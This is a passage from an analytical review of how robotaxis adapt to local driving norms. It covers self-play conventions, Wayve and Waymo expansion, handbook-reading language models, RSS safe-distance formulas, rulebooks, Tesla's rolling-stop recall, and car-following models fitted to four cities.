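Wang and colleagues tested for part of this problem by training five models separately and mixing them in the same traffic. The mixed groups did as well as the unmixed ones, with a success rate of 88.5% in both cases for one saved version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shared Boston model that all five started from and stayed close to. The result eases the worry that conventions will vary by chance between training runs, but all five models could still share a Boston convention that Singapore drivers don't follow.

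In another test, one car used NOMAD and the others replayed the movements of real drivers. The NOMAD car succeeded less often, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the other cars no longer shared its conventions, such as responding when it merges. But a replayed car cannot respond to anything, so a driver who knew every local custom might have failed in some of the same scenes.

### Choosing a convention from a few observations

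A small amount of local data may be enough to choose between conventions. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated drivers on a small grid, with 1 point for reaching a goal, −5 for hitting another driver and −0.1 for hitting a wall. They repeated the training 20 times, and all the drivers learned to keep left in some runs and right in others. A driver from a keep-left run did badly when placed among nine from a keep-right run.

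They then gave the model a few observations of the group it would join, each consisting of a situation and what a driver did in it. The new objective was:

objective = reward from driving + λ × Σ log π(a | s), summed over the observations

The second term rises as the model becomes more likely to take the observed action a in the observed situation s. Lerer and Peysakhovich set λ, the weight on this term, to 1. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for the model to adopt the group's convention. A model trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove poorly.

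So few observations can be enough because self-play teaches the model to drive, and the observations only have to push it towards one of the conventions it might have reached anyway. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as enlarging the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training reaches the local convention. At the narrowing, if 30% of northern drivers and 50% of southern drivers went at the start of training, the cars would end up with "south first". A few observations of northern drivers going and southern drivers waiting could reverse those figures, and training would then lead to "north first".

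Lerer and Peysakhovich also looked at a convention that self-play rarely finds. In their game, two players could each collect plants worth 1 point or go to a stag, which gave them 5 points each if they arrived together and nothing if one came alone. Players who learned by self-play alone never settled on hunting together, because going to the stag earns nothing unless the partner goes too. Players who also learned from a moderate number of observations of hunters often did. The Pittsburgh left may be such a convention. It saves time for the queue, but turning early is dangerous until oncoming drivers expect it, so cars that practise only with each other might never discover it.

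The method assumes that the local group follows one stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it. Real traffic is less consistent. At the Braunschweig narrowing, order of arrival did not reliably predict who went first, so the majority of 20 observations there could easily be misleading. The observations must also include the situation in question, and a car might drive for days before it met another car at a narrowing. Still, Lerer and Peysakhovich's result supports a modest version of the view, in which a car learns most of what it needs from a map and self-play, and the rest from a few well-chosen local recordings.

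### What Wayve says about new cities

Wayve, a British company, claims to have shown on real roads that one general model can drive in cities absent from its training data. Its cars don't use high-definition maps, so its claim is about the general model alone. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90 cities of a tour of Europe, North America and Asia, which took 90 days. Wayve says it used the same model everywhere, with no retraining and no code for particular regions. Wayve (2026) said in February that it had driven in more than 500 cities within a year this way.

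These are company statements, and the details of the first 90 cities make the claim narrower than it sounds. Wayve says 62% of the cities were new to its test fleet, but it had sparse training data from carmakers or other fleets for 47%, and only 14%, or about 13 cities, had no earlier data. Its own fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the training data also included a good deal of driving from some of the countries on the tour.

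A person supervised the model throughout its more than 10,000 hours of driving. Wayve's account of the tour omits how often a person had to take over, so it is hard to judge how well the model drove in the 13 unfamiliar cities. A car can also get through a city safely while hesitating at every gap a local driver would take.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve said that when it expanded from Britain to the United States, 500 hours of American driving data, gathered over eight weeks, brought its model close to its British performance. That is very little data for a whole country, which fits the idea that a general model is nearly enough. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's results similarly, and think such models can move without new data to cities that resemble those in training, but need local demonstrations where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

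Wayve launched its first robotaxi service with Uber in London in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars still had people behind the wheel (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). London is one of the cities where Wayve has its own data, so a lack of local examples is unlikely to be the main reason for keeping people in the driver's seat.

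### Where Waymo drives and how it prepares

Waymo carries passengers without a driver on a much larger scale. In September 2026, its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* reported service in 15 major US cities and more than half a million trips a week. Waymo (2026) had reported ten cities in March. The company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, and later that month Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

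Waymo's expansion from ten cities to 15 in under six months suggests that a new American city requires fairly little adaptation, though launch dates don't show how much local driving came first. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers over 270 million miles through June 2026. That analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but none of the three cities it opened to everyone in October. Crash rates are also weak evidence of whether a car follows local norms.

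Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) supports the use of maps more than the idea of skipping local experience. It describes detailed maps as a kind of memory that leaves the car's computer free to deal with whatever is new or moving. The company also trains its system in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. But it maintains that nothing can replace driving with nobody at the wheel, because simulation and human supervision can hide difficulties that a car would have to handle alone.

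Abroad, Waymo has begun with local human driving. In London, manual driving started in December 2025 (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*). By late January, about 24 cars with human drivers were mapping the streets and collecting data (Coast FM, 2026, *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'*). In April, Waymo said that local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles and that it had used their driving to train its system in a simulated London. The cars then began to drive themselves with specialists behind the wheel. At that point, Waymo aimed to open a driverless service in the city by the end of the year, subject to government approval.

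Preparation in Tokyo has taken longer. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began driving Waymo's cars by hand in April 2025, in seven central wards, according to The Robot Report. Ichiro Kawanabe, a director of Nihon Kotsu, said in March 2026 that the purpose was to provide "the driving data necessary to adapt" Waymo's system to Tokyo. By September, the cars were driving themselves under the supervision of Nihon Kotsu crews. Waymo plans to offer its first driverless public trips there in 2027, if regulators approve, and eventually to run about 100 cars. It will also test Toyota vehicles in Japan that year, according to *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026).

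Waymo's plans for Germany likewise start with street mapping and specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo is also preparing services in Madrid and Toronto, and hopes to carry its first Toronto passengers in 2028.

It is hard to tell how much of this local driving is for learning norms, because Waymo also has to map the streets, adapt to left-hand traffic in London and Tokyo, recognise unfamiliar signs and satisfy regulators. But spending a year or more collecting driving data in Tokyo would be odd if a map and a general model were entirely enough.

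Some local knowledge doesn't need to come from recordings of traffic. A car that drives well in Phoenix still needs British priority rules in London, and its developers can take those from published law. Waymo says a separate safety system checks every path its software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

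## The view that local rules should be written down, and unlawful habits left out

Every city a robotaxi might enter already has a published traffic code, and some researchers and developers would start from that. They would give the vehicle explicit local rules, add numbers where the code is vague, and leave out local drivers' unlawful habits, however common.

The main advantage of a written rule is that people can inspect it. A regulator can read it before the car drives, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the car followed it. Developers can also change it when a car moves to another city. For example, drivers may turn right at a red light in San Francisco but generally not in New York City, so developers would need to change only that rule. A model that learned the turn from thousands of recordings would need retraining, and its developers would have to test it to find out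 whether it still turned on red.

Learned norms may also include illegal habits. A model that imitated the Minnesota drivers might fail to yield at junctions without a marked crosswalk, though the law requires it, and one that imitated highway traffic in Ann Arbor would speed.

### A language model that reads the handbook

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to correct a driving plan made for somewhere else. Their system, LLaDA, needs no training and works in four steps:

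1. A driver or a planning program supplies the plan (such as "turn right"), the location, a description of the scene and anything unexpected, such as a honk.
2. GPT-4 picks out one or two keywords.
3. The system finds the paragraphs of the local driver's handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 reads the paragraphs and revises the plan.

LLaDA uses written rules to help explain why other drivers honk. In one example, a car in New York plans to turn right at a red light and another driver honks at it. LLaDA changes the plan to waiting, because the city prohibits the turn. In another, a Californian in the left lane of a German motorway is repeatedly honked at from behind, and LLaDA advises moving right because the left lane is for overtaking and faster traffic.

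A third example is less convincing. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German highway, LLaDA's instruction is to move right, which is the American rule. In slow traffic there, drivers in the left lane move left and everyone else moves right, which opens a corridor between them. A driver in the left lane who followed LLaDA's instruction would move into the emergency vehicle's path.

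To assess the advice more systematically, Li and colleagues showed 24 people eight situations along with the relevant local law. Participants judged that the advice strictly followed the law in 70.3% of their answers and found it very or extremely useful in 82.8%. In at least one answer in eight, they therefore found the advice useful but not strictly lawful, even though the system is meant to apply the law.

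They also tested LLaDA with a planner that was trained on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and then used in Boston. Over three seconds, the planned path was on average 0.63 metres from the human driver's path without LLaDA and 0.62 metres with it. The collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These differences are too small to show much, particularly without a margin of error. Most three-second stretches of driving probably don't involve any rule that differs between the two cities, so a test restricted to those that do would be more informative.

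LLaDA was also too slow to run while a car was driving, and it depended on an accurate description of the scene. More fundamentally, it can find only what the handbook contains, so it will miss the headlight flash that invites a Pittsburgh left if the handbook leaves that out. People who want to keep unlawful habits out of the car may not mind, but LLaDA will also miss lawful courtesies that nobody wrote down.

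### What models know about rules in six countries

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested whether models that interpret images can apply local rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They cover perception (what the scene contains), prediction, planning and a category called region, in which the model has to work out the country and answer a question about its rules. None of the questions name the country. The researchers checked each scene against the rules of the other countries to keep only questions that depended on local rules.

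They tested seven fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and two versions they trained on the benchmark. The table shows the results for InternVL3-8B, the most accurate of the seven without help. The last two columns are unweighted averages of its scores in the four categories.

| Country | Perception, no rule | Perception, rule supplied | All categories, no rule | All categories, rule supplied |
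|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 74% | 64% | 73% |
| India | 87% | 86% | 72% | 76% |
| Japan | 18% | 96% | 48% | 79% |
| Singapore | 80% | 83% | 66% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 84% | 85% | 64% | 70% |
| United States | 93% | 95% | 72% | 82% |

Across all the questions, the relevant rule raised this model's accuracy from 61.0% to 77.2%. The other six gained between 12 and 19 points.

Japan accounts for nearly all of the improvement in perception. The model scored 18% there, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its errors were systematic. Ma and colleagues mention Japan's stop sign, an inverted triangle, which the models often detected without connecting it to the right rule. Much of the gap between countries in perception may therefore be due to a few unfamiliar signs. That would fit this view well, since developers can add a few signs to a list.

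However, supplying the rule helps partly because the rule itself contains clues to the answer. InternVL3-8B answered 65.5% of questions correctly with the rule but no picture, more than with the picture but no rule. A model in a car also has to find the relevant rule and recognise that the situation calls for it, whereas the benchmark supplied it.

The researchers then gave InternVL3-8B an irrelevant rule from the same country instead of the right one. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 63% on the perception questions and from 61% to 40% on the region questions. Its weighted accuracy across all questions was about 57%, slightly below the 61% it scored with no rule. A car that kept using the source city's rule after a move might do even worse, because that rule would fit the situation but be wrong. The benchmark doesn't include this case.

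Providing a whole handbook instead of one rule made little difference to InternVL3-8B but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's planning accuracy from 83% to 51%. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of InternVL3-8B to give the same answers without a handbook as it gave with one, which raised its unaided accuracy to 77.3%. They didn't show it the correct answers, but they trained and tested it on the same questions, so it isn't clear how well it would do on new ones.

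All of these results come from models answering questions, and none of the models drove. A robotaxi also has data on which country it is in, so part of the test's difficulty would not arise on the road.

One entry in the handbook behind the benchmark gives yielding "by law" as the expected action at an Indian zebra crossing without traffic lights, but adds "in practice slow and assert". Writing local rules down therefore doesn't settle whether a car should follow the law or the practice.

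### A formula for a safe distance

Driving software needs a specific number for the "safe distance" that a handbook may tell drivers to keep. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a way to calculate it. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

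They argue that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car was a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and repeat the test whenever it changed the planning software. A formula lets engineers prove some properties in advance.

RSS assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake hard and that the car behind takes a moment to respond. The shortest safe distance between them is:

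d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, that it is still accelerating at a. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking it may use. The last is the front car's stopping distance at b_max, the hardest braking the formula allows for. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

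Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or harder, the safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres. If it will brake at 6 m/s² or harder, its stopping distance falls from 32 to 21.3 metres and the safe distance falls to 15.0 metres.

These distances correspond to gaps of 1.7 seconds and 1.0 second. Both are shorter than the average gap on local roads in Ann Arbor, so neither setting would make a car keep an unusually long distance there. A regulator could choose the longer distance for one city and the shorter one for a city with denser traffic. But the shorter distance is safe only if the car brakes harder when it has to. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre,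 so the 6 m/s² setting relies on emergency braking.

The guarantee also depends on b_max, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If that car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance at the second setting rises from 15.0 to 17.8 metres, and a car following at 15.0 metres could hit it. If b_max were infinite, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary. At the first setting, the following car would then have to stay almost 40 metres back, which would leave plenty of room for other drivers to cut in. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, as a compromise between safety and traffic flow.

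When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car keeps to the assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof using theorem-proving software and turns the model into code that keeps the guarantee. Nobody can give a comparable proof for a limit inferred from recordings without first writing it down.

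RSS is a constraint that people choose instead of inferring it from drivers. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) suggests that each jurisdiction could adjust RSS to local roads and driving cultures, much as it sets speed limits. One country might require more distance, while another might want automated cars to fit more smoothly into traffic. Mobileye has a reason to want this flexibility. According to its *Driving Policy*, drivers in Massachusetts and California negotiate quite differently even though the rules are identical, so a car could not learn how to drive in each state from the text of the law alone.

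Adjusting the numbers can represent only some of these differences. Under RSS, right of way is "given, not taken", so a car must not insist on priority when somebody else fails to yield. This rule prevents crashes, but it doesn't determine when a car should give up its own priority as a courtesy. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Somebody still has to find that out, quite possibly by studying local drivers.

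### A standard for what to expect of others

RSS, like any similar model, needs assumptions about other road users. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions developers must consider. Slides on the draft from IEEE (2022) cover several common situations. When a car is following another vehicle, the developer must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle ahead, and when it is passing a pedestrian, some maximum sideways speed and response time for the pedestrian.

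The slides give these limits as symbols without values. They mention only two relevant numbers that regulators had already set, the 5 m/s² threshold for emergency manoeuvres and a German rule that lets a car assume the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s². The IEEE working group's page, *WG*, describes a further 2024 document that helps developers identify suitable ranges. According to the page, the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

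The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A literature review for the standard found average walking speeds at junctions of about 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, and a maximum running speed of 12.4, about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A car programmed to allow for every pedestrian sprinting into the road at that speed could hardly drive down a street with a busy pavement.

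For junctions, the draft tells developers to consider that other people may violate the right of way or give it up. It also lists support for regional differences as one attribute of a good safety model. A car in Pittsburgh could therefore predict that an oncoming driver will turn left early without ever making that turn itself. This distinction is useful in the dispute over unlawful habits, because a car has to account for them to predict what other people will do, even if its developers never let it copy them.

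### Ranking the rules

Written rules can conflict. For example, a car may have to either cross the centre line or pass too close to a cyclist. A rulebook handles such conflicts by ranking the rules. The car compares the highest-ranked rule that each path would break and takes the path for which that rule ranks lower. If it is the same rule for both paths, the car takes the path that breaks it less. Some rules may not be ranked relative to each other, in which case the rulebook may not determine which path to take.

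Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, compared a rulebook with models that learned from people's preferences. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and showed pairs of videos to 65 people who had driven in North America. The viewers picked the more reasonable driving in each pair, giving 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. Experts at Motional had ranked the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these answers. They put avoiding collisions with pedestrians first, and rules about speed and staying in lane near the bottom.

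The rulebook matched the crowd's choice on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. When a small decision tree handled the other 118 pairs, agreement across all pairs was 78.4%. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each rule, reached 79.1%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3%. The typical viewer agreed with the crowd's overall ranking 84.1% of the time. Given margins of two to three points, the rulebook did about as well as logistic regression, and anyone can see why it chose a path.

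The rulebook also handled one serious case better. When viewers had to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle, 29 of 34 preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the two collisions the same way, because hitting a pedestrian breaks its top rule. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome. A developer could give collisions more weight in training, but that would put a written priority into the learned model.

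The strict ranking failed in another case. One path passed much too close to a vehicle on the right, while the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Keeping to the correct side was the higher rule, so the close pass ranked better under the rulebook, but all 14 viewers preferred the path that went over the line. Helou and colleagues suggest letting a car ignore a small violation of a higher rule, with the threshold learned from data. This is a sensible fix, but it weakens the aim of leaving unlawful habits out, because somebody would now decide how much law-breaking is reasonable.

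The study doesn't show whether the ranking should change between cities. All the viewers had driven in North America, and the scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, so reordering them by hand for every city would take a lot of work. But the comparison would be easy to repeat with viewers in Singapore or Pittsburgh, and the pairs they disagreed on would show which rules needed a local ranking.

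### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla gave its cars an unlawful habit on purpose. In October 2020, it released software that let cars using a test version of its Full Self-Driving feature roll through junctions where every driver faces a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the cars could do this at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function.
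2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on 20 January to issue a recall. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and a software update turned the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. The report gives an increased risk of collision as the reason and doesn't mention traffic law, but most US states require a full stop at a stop sign, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*.

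The Tesla case supports writing rules down, even though the rule was unlawful. Because Tesla had stated the conditions for rolling through a stop sign, officials could discuss them and the company could switch the function off. If a model had learned the habit from human drivers, there might have been no list of conditions to examine and no single function to remove.

Tesla's conditions also weaken the usual defence of such habits, which is that other drivers expect them. The cars rolled through only when they detected no relevant moving traffic nearby, so a full stop would have surprised nobody, except perhaps a driver following behind. The function therefore saved the passenger a little time but could do very little to make the car more predictable.

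### When lawful driving surprises people

The case for breaking a rule is stronger when others are close by and expect it. On a highway where most traffic is well above the limit, a car that keeps to the limit makes many drivers brake or change lanes. In most of the California crashes that Peng and colleagues examined, another driver ran into the automated vehicle. That fits this concern, but it isn't clear how many of the automated vehicles were doing something that the law required and local drivers did not expect.

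A robotaxi can be more cautious than the law requires. No traffic code requires it to refuse a 6-second gap, for example, so its developers could make it more decisive without letting it break any rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about changing lanes. They reject the idea that the legal duty of care requires a car to wait for a gap in which nobody else has to adjust at all, which would block traffic in most places.

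Waymo has moved in this direction. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, describing its cars as now "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. Waymo is well placed to know how passive cars affect traffic, but it also has a commercial interest in faster trips, and Ludwick's statement included no figures on crashes or delays.

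Pedestrians noticed the more assertive driving too. One man told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw another creep forward before a person had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo said that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable. That may be true for the driver behind, but the same habit can alarm pedestrians, and the man in the crosswalk said he was "taken off guard".

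EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* says the Journal also documented rolling stops and illegal U-turns, which go beyond assertive driving. These reports don't establish whether Waymo intended the manoeuvres, its model learned them from human drivers, or they were mistakes. Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the change in driving style undermines the case for robotaxis, since safety is one of their main benefits.

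Obeying the law also takes more than obeying signs. A police officer may direct drivers through a red light, and a driver who ignored the officer would then be breaking the law. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. A list of posted rules would not have been enough in these situations.

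### Which habits a car may copy

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a middle course. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, so a company could not defend a dangerous habit just by showing that most people in London have it. The Act also requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself legally, which it defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This test is demanding but does not require zero risk, and it leaves regulators to decide how to treat a car that edges over a line to give a cyclist room.

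A car that strictly obeys the law can still learn a great deal from local drivers. The law rarely fixes how long a gap a driver should accept, how firmly to brake for a zebra crossing or how to take turns in a merge, so the car could copy local practice. It could also let an oncoming driver make a Pittsburgh left, since a driver with a green light can usually wait a moment. It is less clear whether the car could lawfully make one itself, because lawyers could argue over whether a stationary car whose driver is waving is still a hazard to which the turning car must yield. A strict developer would probably have the car wait.

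The case for allowing some unlawful habits is strongest where other drivers clearly expect the behaviour, refusing it creates a risk of its own, and nobody else is harmed. Keeping pace with traffic slightly above the limit on an open highway might qualify, as might briefly crossing a centre line to pass a cyclist, or making an invited Pittsburgh left when nobody is in the crosswalk. A rolling stop at an empty junction would not qualify, because no other driver is there to expect it. Neither would passing a stopped school bus, however many local drivers do it. Any exception would still have to be written down, with conditions as explicit as Tesla's, or regulators would have no way to check the limits on the car's law-breaking.

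## How far driving norms differ between cities

The four views disagree mainly about how differently drivers would behave in two cities with the same road layouts, traffic and laws. If the difference is large, a self-driving car needs to learn from each city's drivers, but if it is small, a map, a traffic count and a copy of the traffic code should be nearly enough.

Most comparisons of drivers in different places can't show how far driving norms differ, because the roads or the traffic also differed. Lu and colleagues, for example, compared fast German highways with congested Chinese and American ones.

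### Roundabouts and merges that nearly match

The INTERACTION recordings come closest to a fair comparison. Zhan and colleagues filmed a roundabout without stop signs in each of the United States, Germany and China. At all three, entering drivers must yield to cars already inside. In Germany and China, they also filmed a zipper merge, where drivers from two lanes are supposed to take turns. Traffic keeps right in all three countries.

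| Site | Minutes recorded | Vehicles | Vehicles per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US roundabout | 41 | 965 | 24 |
| German roundabout | 55 | 1,083 | 20 |
| Chinese roundabout | 24 | 227 | 9 |
| German merge | 38 | 574 | 15 |
| Chinese merge | 95 | 10,359 | 109 |

The American and German roundabouts had fairly similar traffic, but the Chinese one was less than half as busy as either. Drivers entering it would often have found a long gap and had no reason to take a short one, so they could look patient whatever their habits. The merges are less comparable. The German one is on a city street, while the Chinese one is at a highway entrance, where the count includes vehicles in neighbouring lanes that took no part in the zipper merge. Zhan and colleagues note that speeds at the two are similar in heavy traffic, so a fair comparison would use only the busy periods.

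The paper describes the driving cultures of these countries as remarkably distinct, but it presents the recordings mainly for others to analyse and does not estimate how much of the difference remains after accounting for traffic. A simple first step would be to count how often drivers strictly alternate at each merge.

### Courtesy at stop signs and yield signs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared two of the countries, the United States and Germany, in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*. They selected 219 encounters between a car entering a roundabout and a car already inside: 168 from a busy American roundabout with stop signs, 25 from the American roundabout in the table above and 26 from the German one. They did not use the Chinese roundabout.

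Their model gives each driver a reward with three weighted parts:

reward = w₁ × egoism + w₂ × courtesy + w₃ × confidence

Egoism covers the driver's own progress, comfort and safety. Courtesy is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other driver's probable actions on an empty road and their probable actions now. If the driver doesn't affect the other, D is 0 and courtesy is 1. Confidence is high when one response from the other driver is much more likely than any other, so the driver knows what to expect. The method re-estimates the weights of these parts during each encounter. The table shows the share of time each part dominated among entering drivers.

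| Roundabout | Encounters | Courtesy | Egoism | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, stop signs | 168 | 49% | 27% | 23% |
| US, yield signs | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 14% | 35% | 51% |

Courtesy differed by 18 percentage points between the American stop-sign and yield-sign roundabouts, and by 17 points between the American and German yield-sign roundabouts. Comparing the American stop-sign roundabout directly with the German one would have shown a 35-point gap, which a researcher might have attributed entirely to culture. The 18-point difference may not be due to the signs alone, since the stop-sign roundabout was also busier, with about 36 vehicles a minute. Drivers already inside the yield-sign roundabouts behaved similarly in both countries.

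Wang and colleagues conclude that driving preferences "vary significantly in different cultures", but they report no significance test. If each entering driver were either courteous throughout or not at all, their figures would correspond to about 8 courteous drivers out of 25 in the United States and 4 out of 26 in Germany. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six if the two groups had the same habits. This calculation is approximate because real drivers switched between preferences during an encounter, but 51 encounters at two roundabouts are very little evidence about two countries.

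The scores also mix courtesy with legal duty, because the law requires entering drivers to yield. In one American example, a driver who entered at speed just behind a passing car was rated as confident. If German drivers do this more often, they may just be good at timing their entry, and the driver inside may not mind.

### One formula fitted to four cities

Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, used the nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh, Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, and concluded that each city has its own driving behaviour. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another car. Chandra, Bera and Manocha (2020), in *StylePredict*, give its usual form:

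acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and s is the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap, s*, has three parts. The first, s₀, is the minimum gap in stationary traffic. The second grows with speed and depends on T, the number of seconds the driver stays behind the car ahead. The third applies when the driver is closing in on that car, and Δv is the difference between their speeds. The driver's acceleration is a, and comfortable braking is b.

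For each city, Vasudevan and colleagues simulated the traffic with many combinations of these values and kept the combination that put the simulated cars closest to their recorded positions. The best v₀ was 10 metres per second in all four cities. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted values.

| City | s₀ (m) | T (s) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | Gap when following at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
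| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 m |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.8 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.3 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 m |

When a driver follows at a steady speed, both the acceleration and Δv are zero, and the formula reduces to:

s = (s₀ + v·T) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the square root is 0.968, so the gap is (2 + 2.5)/0.968 = 4.6 metres in Pittsburgh and (1 + 7.5)/0.968 = 8.8 metres in Boston.

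In the models fitted by Vasudevan and colleagues, the Boston driver leaves almost twice as much room as the Pittsburgh driver at 5 metres per second, and follows more closely only below 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. They still call Boston drivers more aggressive, because the Boston model has a smaller minimum gap (s₀). According to *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014), s₀ matters in creeping and standing traffic, while the desired time gap (T) matters in steady following. Comparing s₀ alone therefore mostly shows how closely drivers queue.

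Vasudevan and colleagues class Las Vegas drivers as tailgaters based on their gaps, but as the least aggressive of the four cities' drivers based on their acceleration and braking. Both can be true in the formula. At a steady 5 metres per second, the Las Vegas driver follows more closely than any of the others. But when approaching a stationary car at that speed, the same driver wants a gap of 17.9 metres, compared with 10.4 metres for the Pittsburgh driver, because gentle braking has to start early. Ranking these cities by aggression can therefore give almost any order, depending on the parameter chosen.

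The differences in the fitted values may also exaggerate the differences in driving, because two quite different sets of values can describe similar behaviour. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) found that values fitted to one recording gave errors of about the same size on other recordings.

The chart that Vasudevan and colleagues use to introduce the differences between cities is even weaker evidence. It compares cities by the distance between the recording car and the vehicle ahead, but Motional's operators drove the recording cars. If they spent more time in queues in Boston, their gaps there would be shorter however local people drove. The fitted values don't have this problem because they come from the surrounding traffic.

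### Sixteen types of driving

Vasudevan and colleagues then fitted the formula to each recording separately and grouped the results into types without using the city labels. Their planner, AdaptiveDriver, observes the surrounding traffic for two seconds and chooses the type that seems to fit. It uses that type to predict how the other cars would react to each path the planner could take. The planner did best with 16 types, far more than the number of cities.

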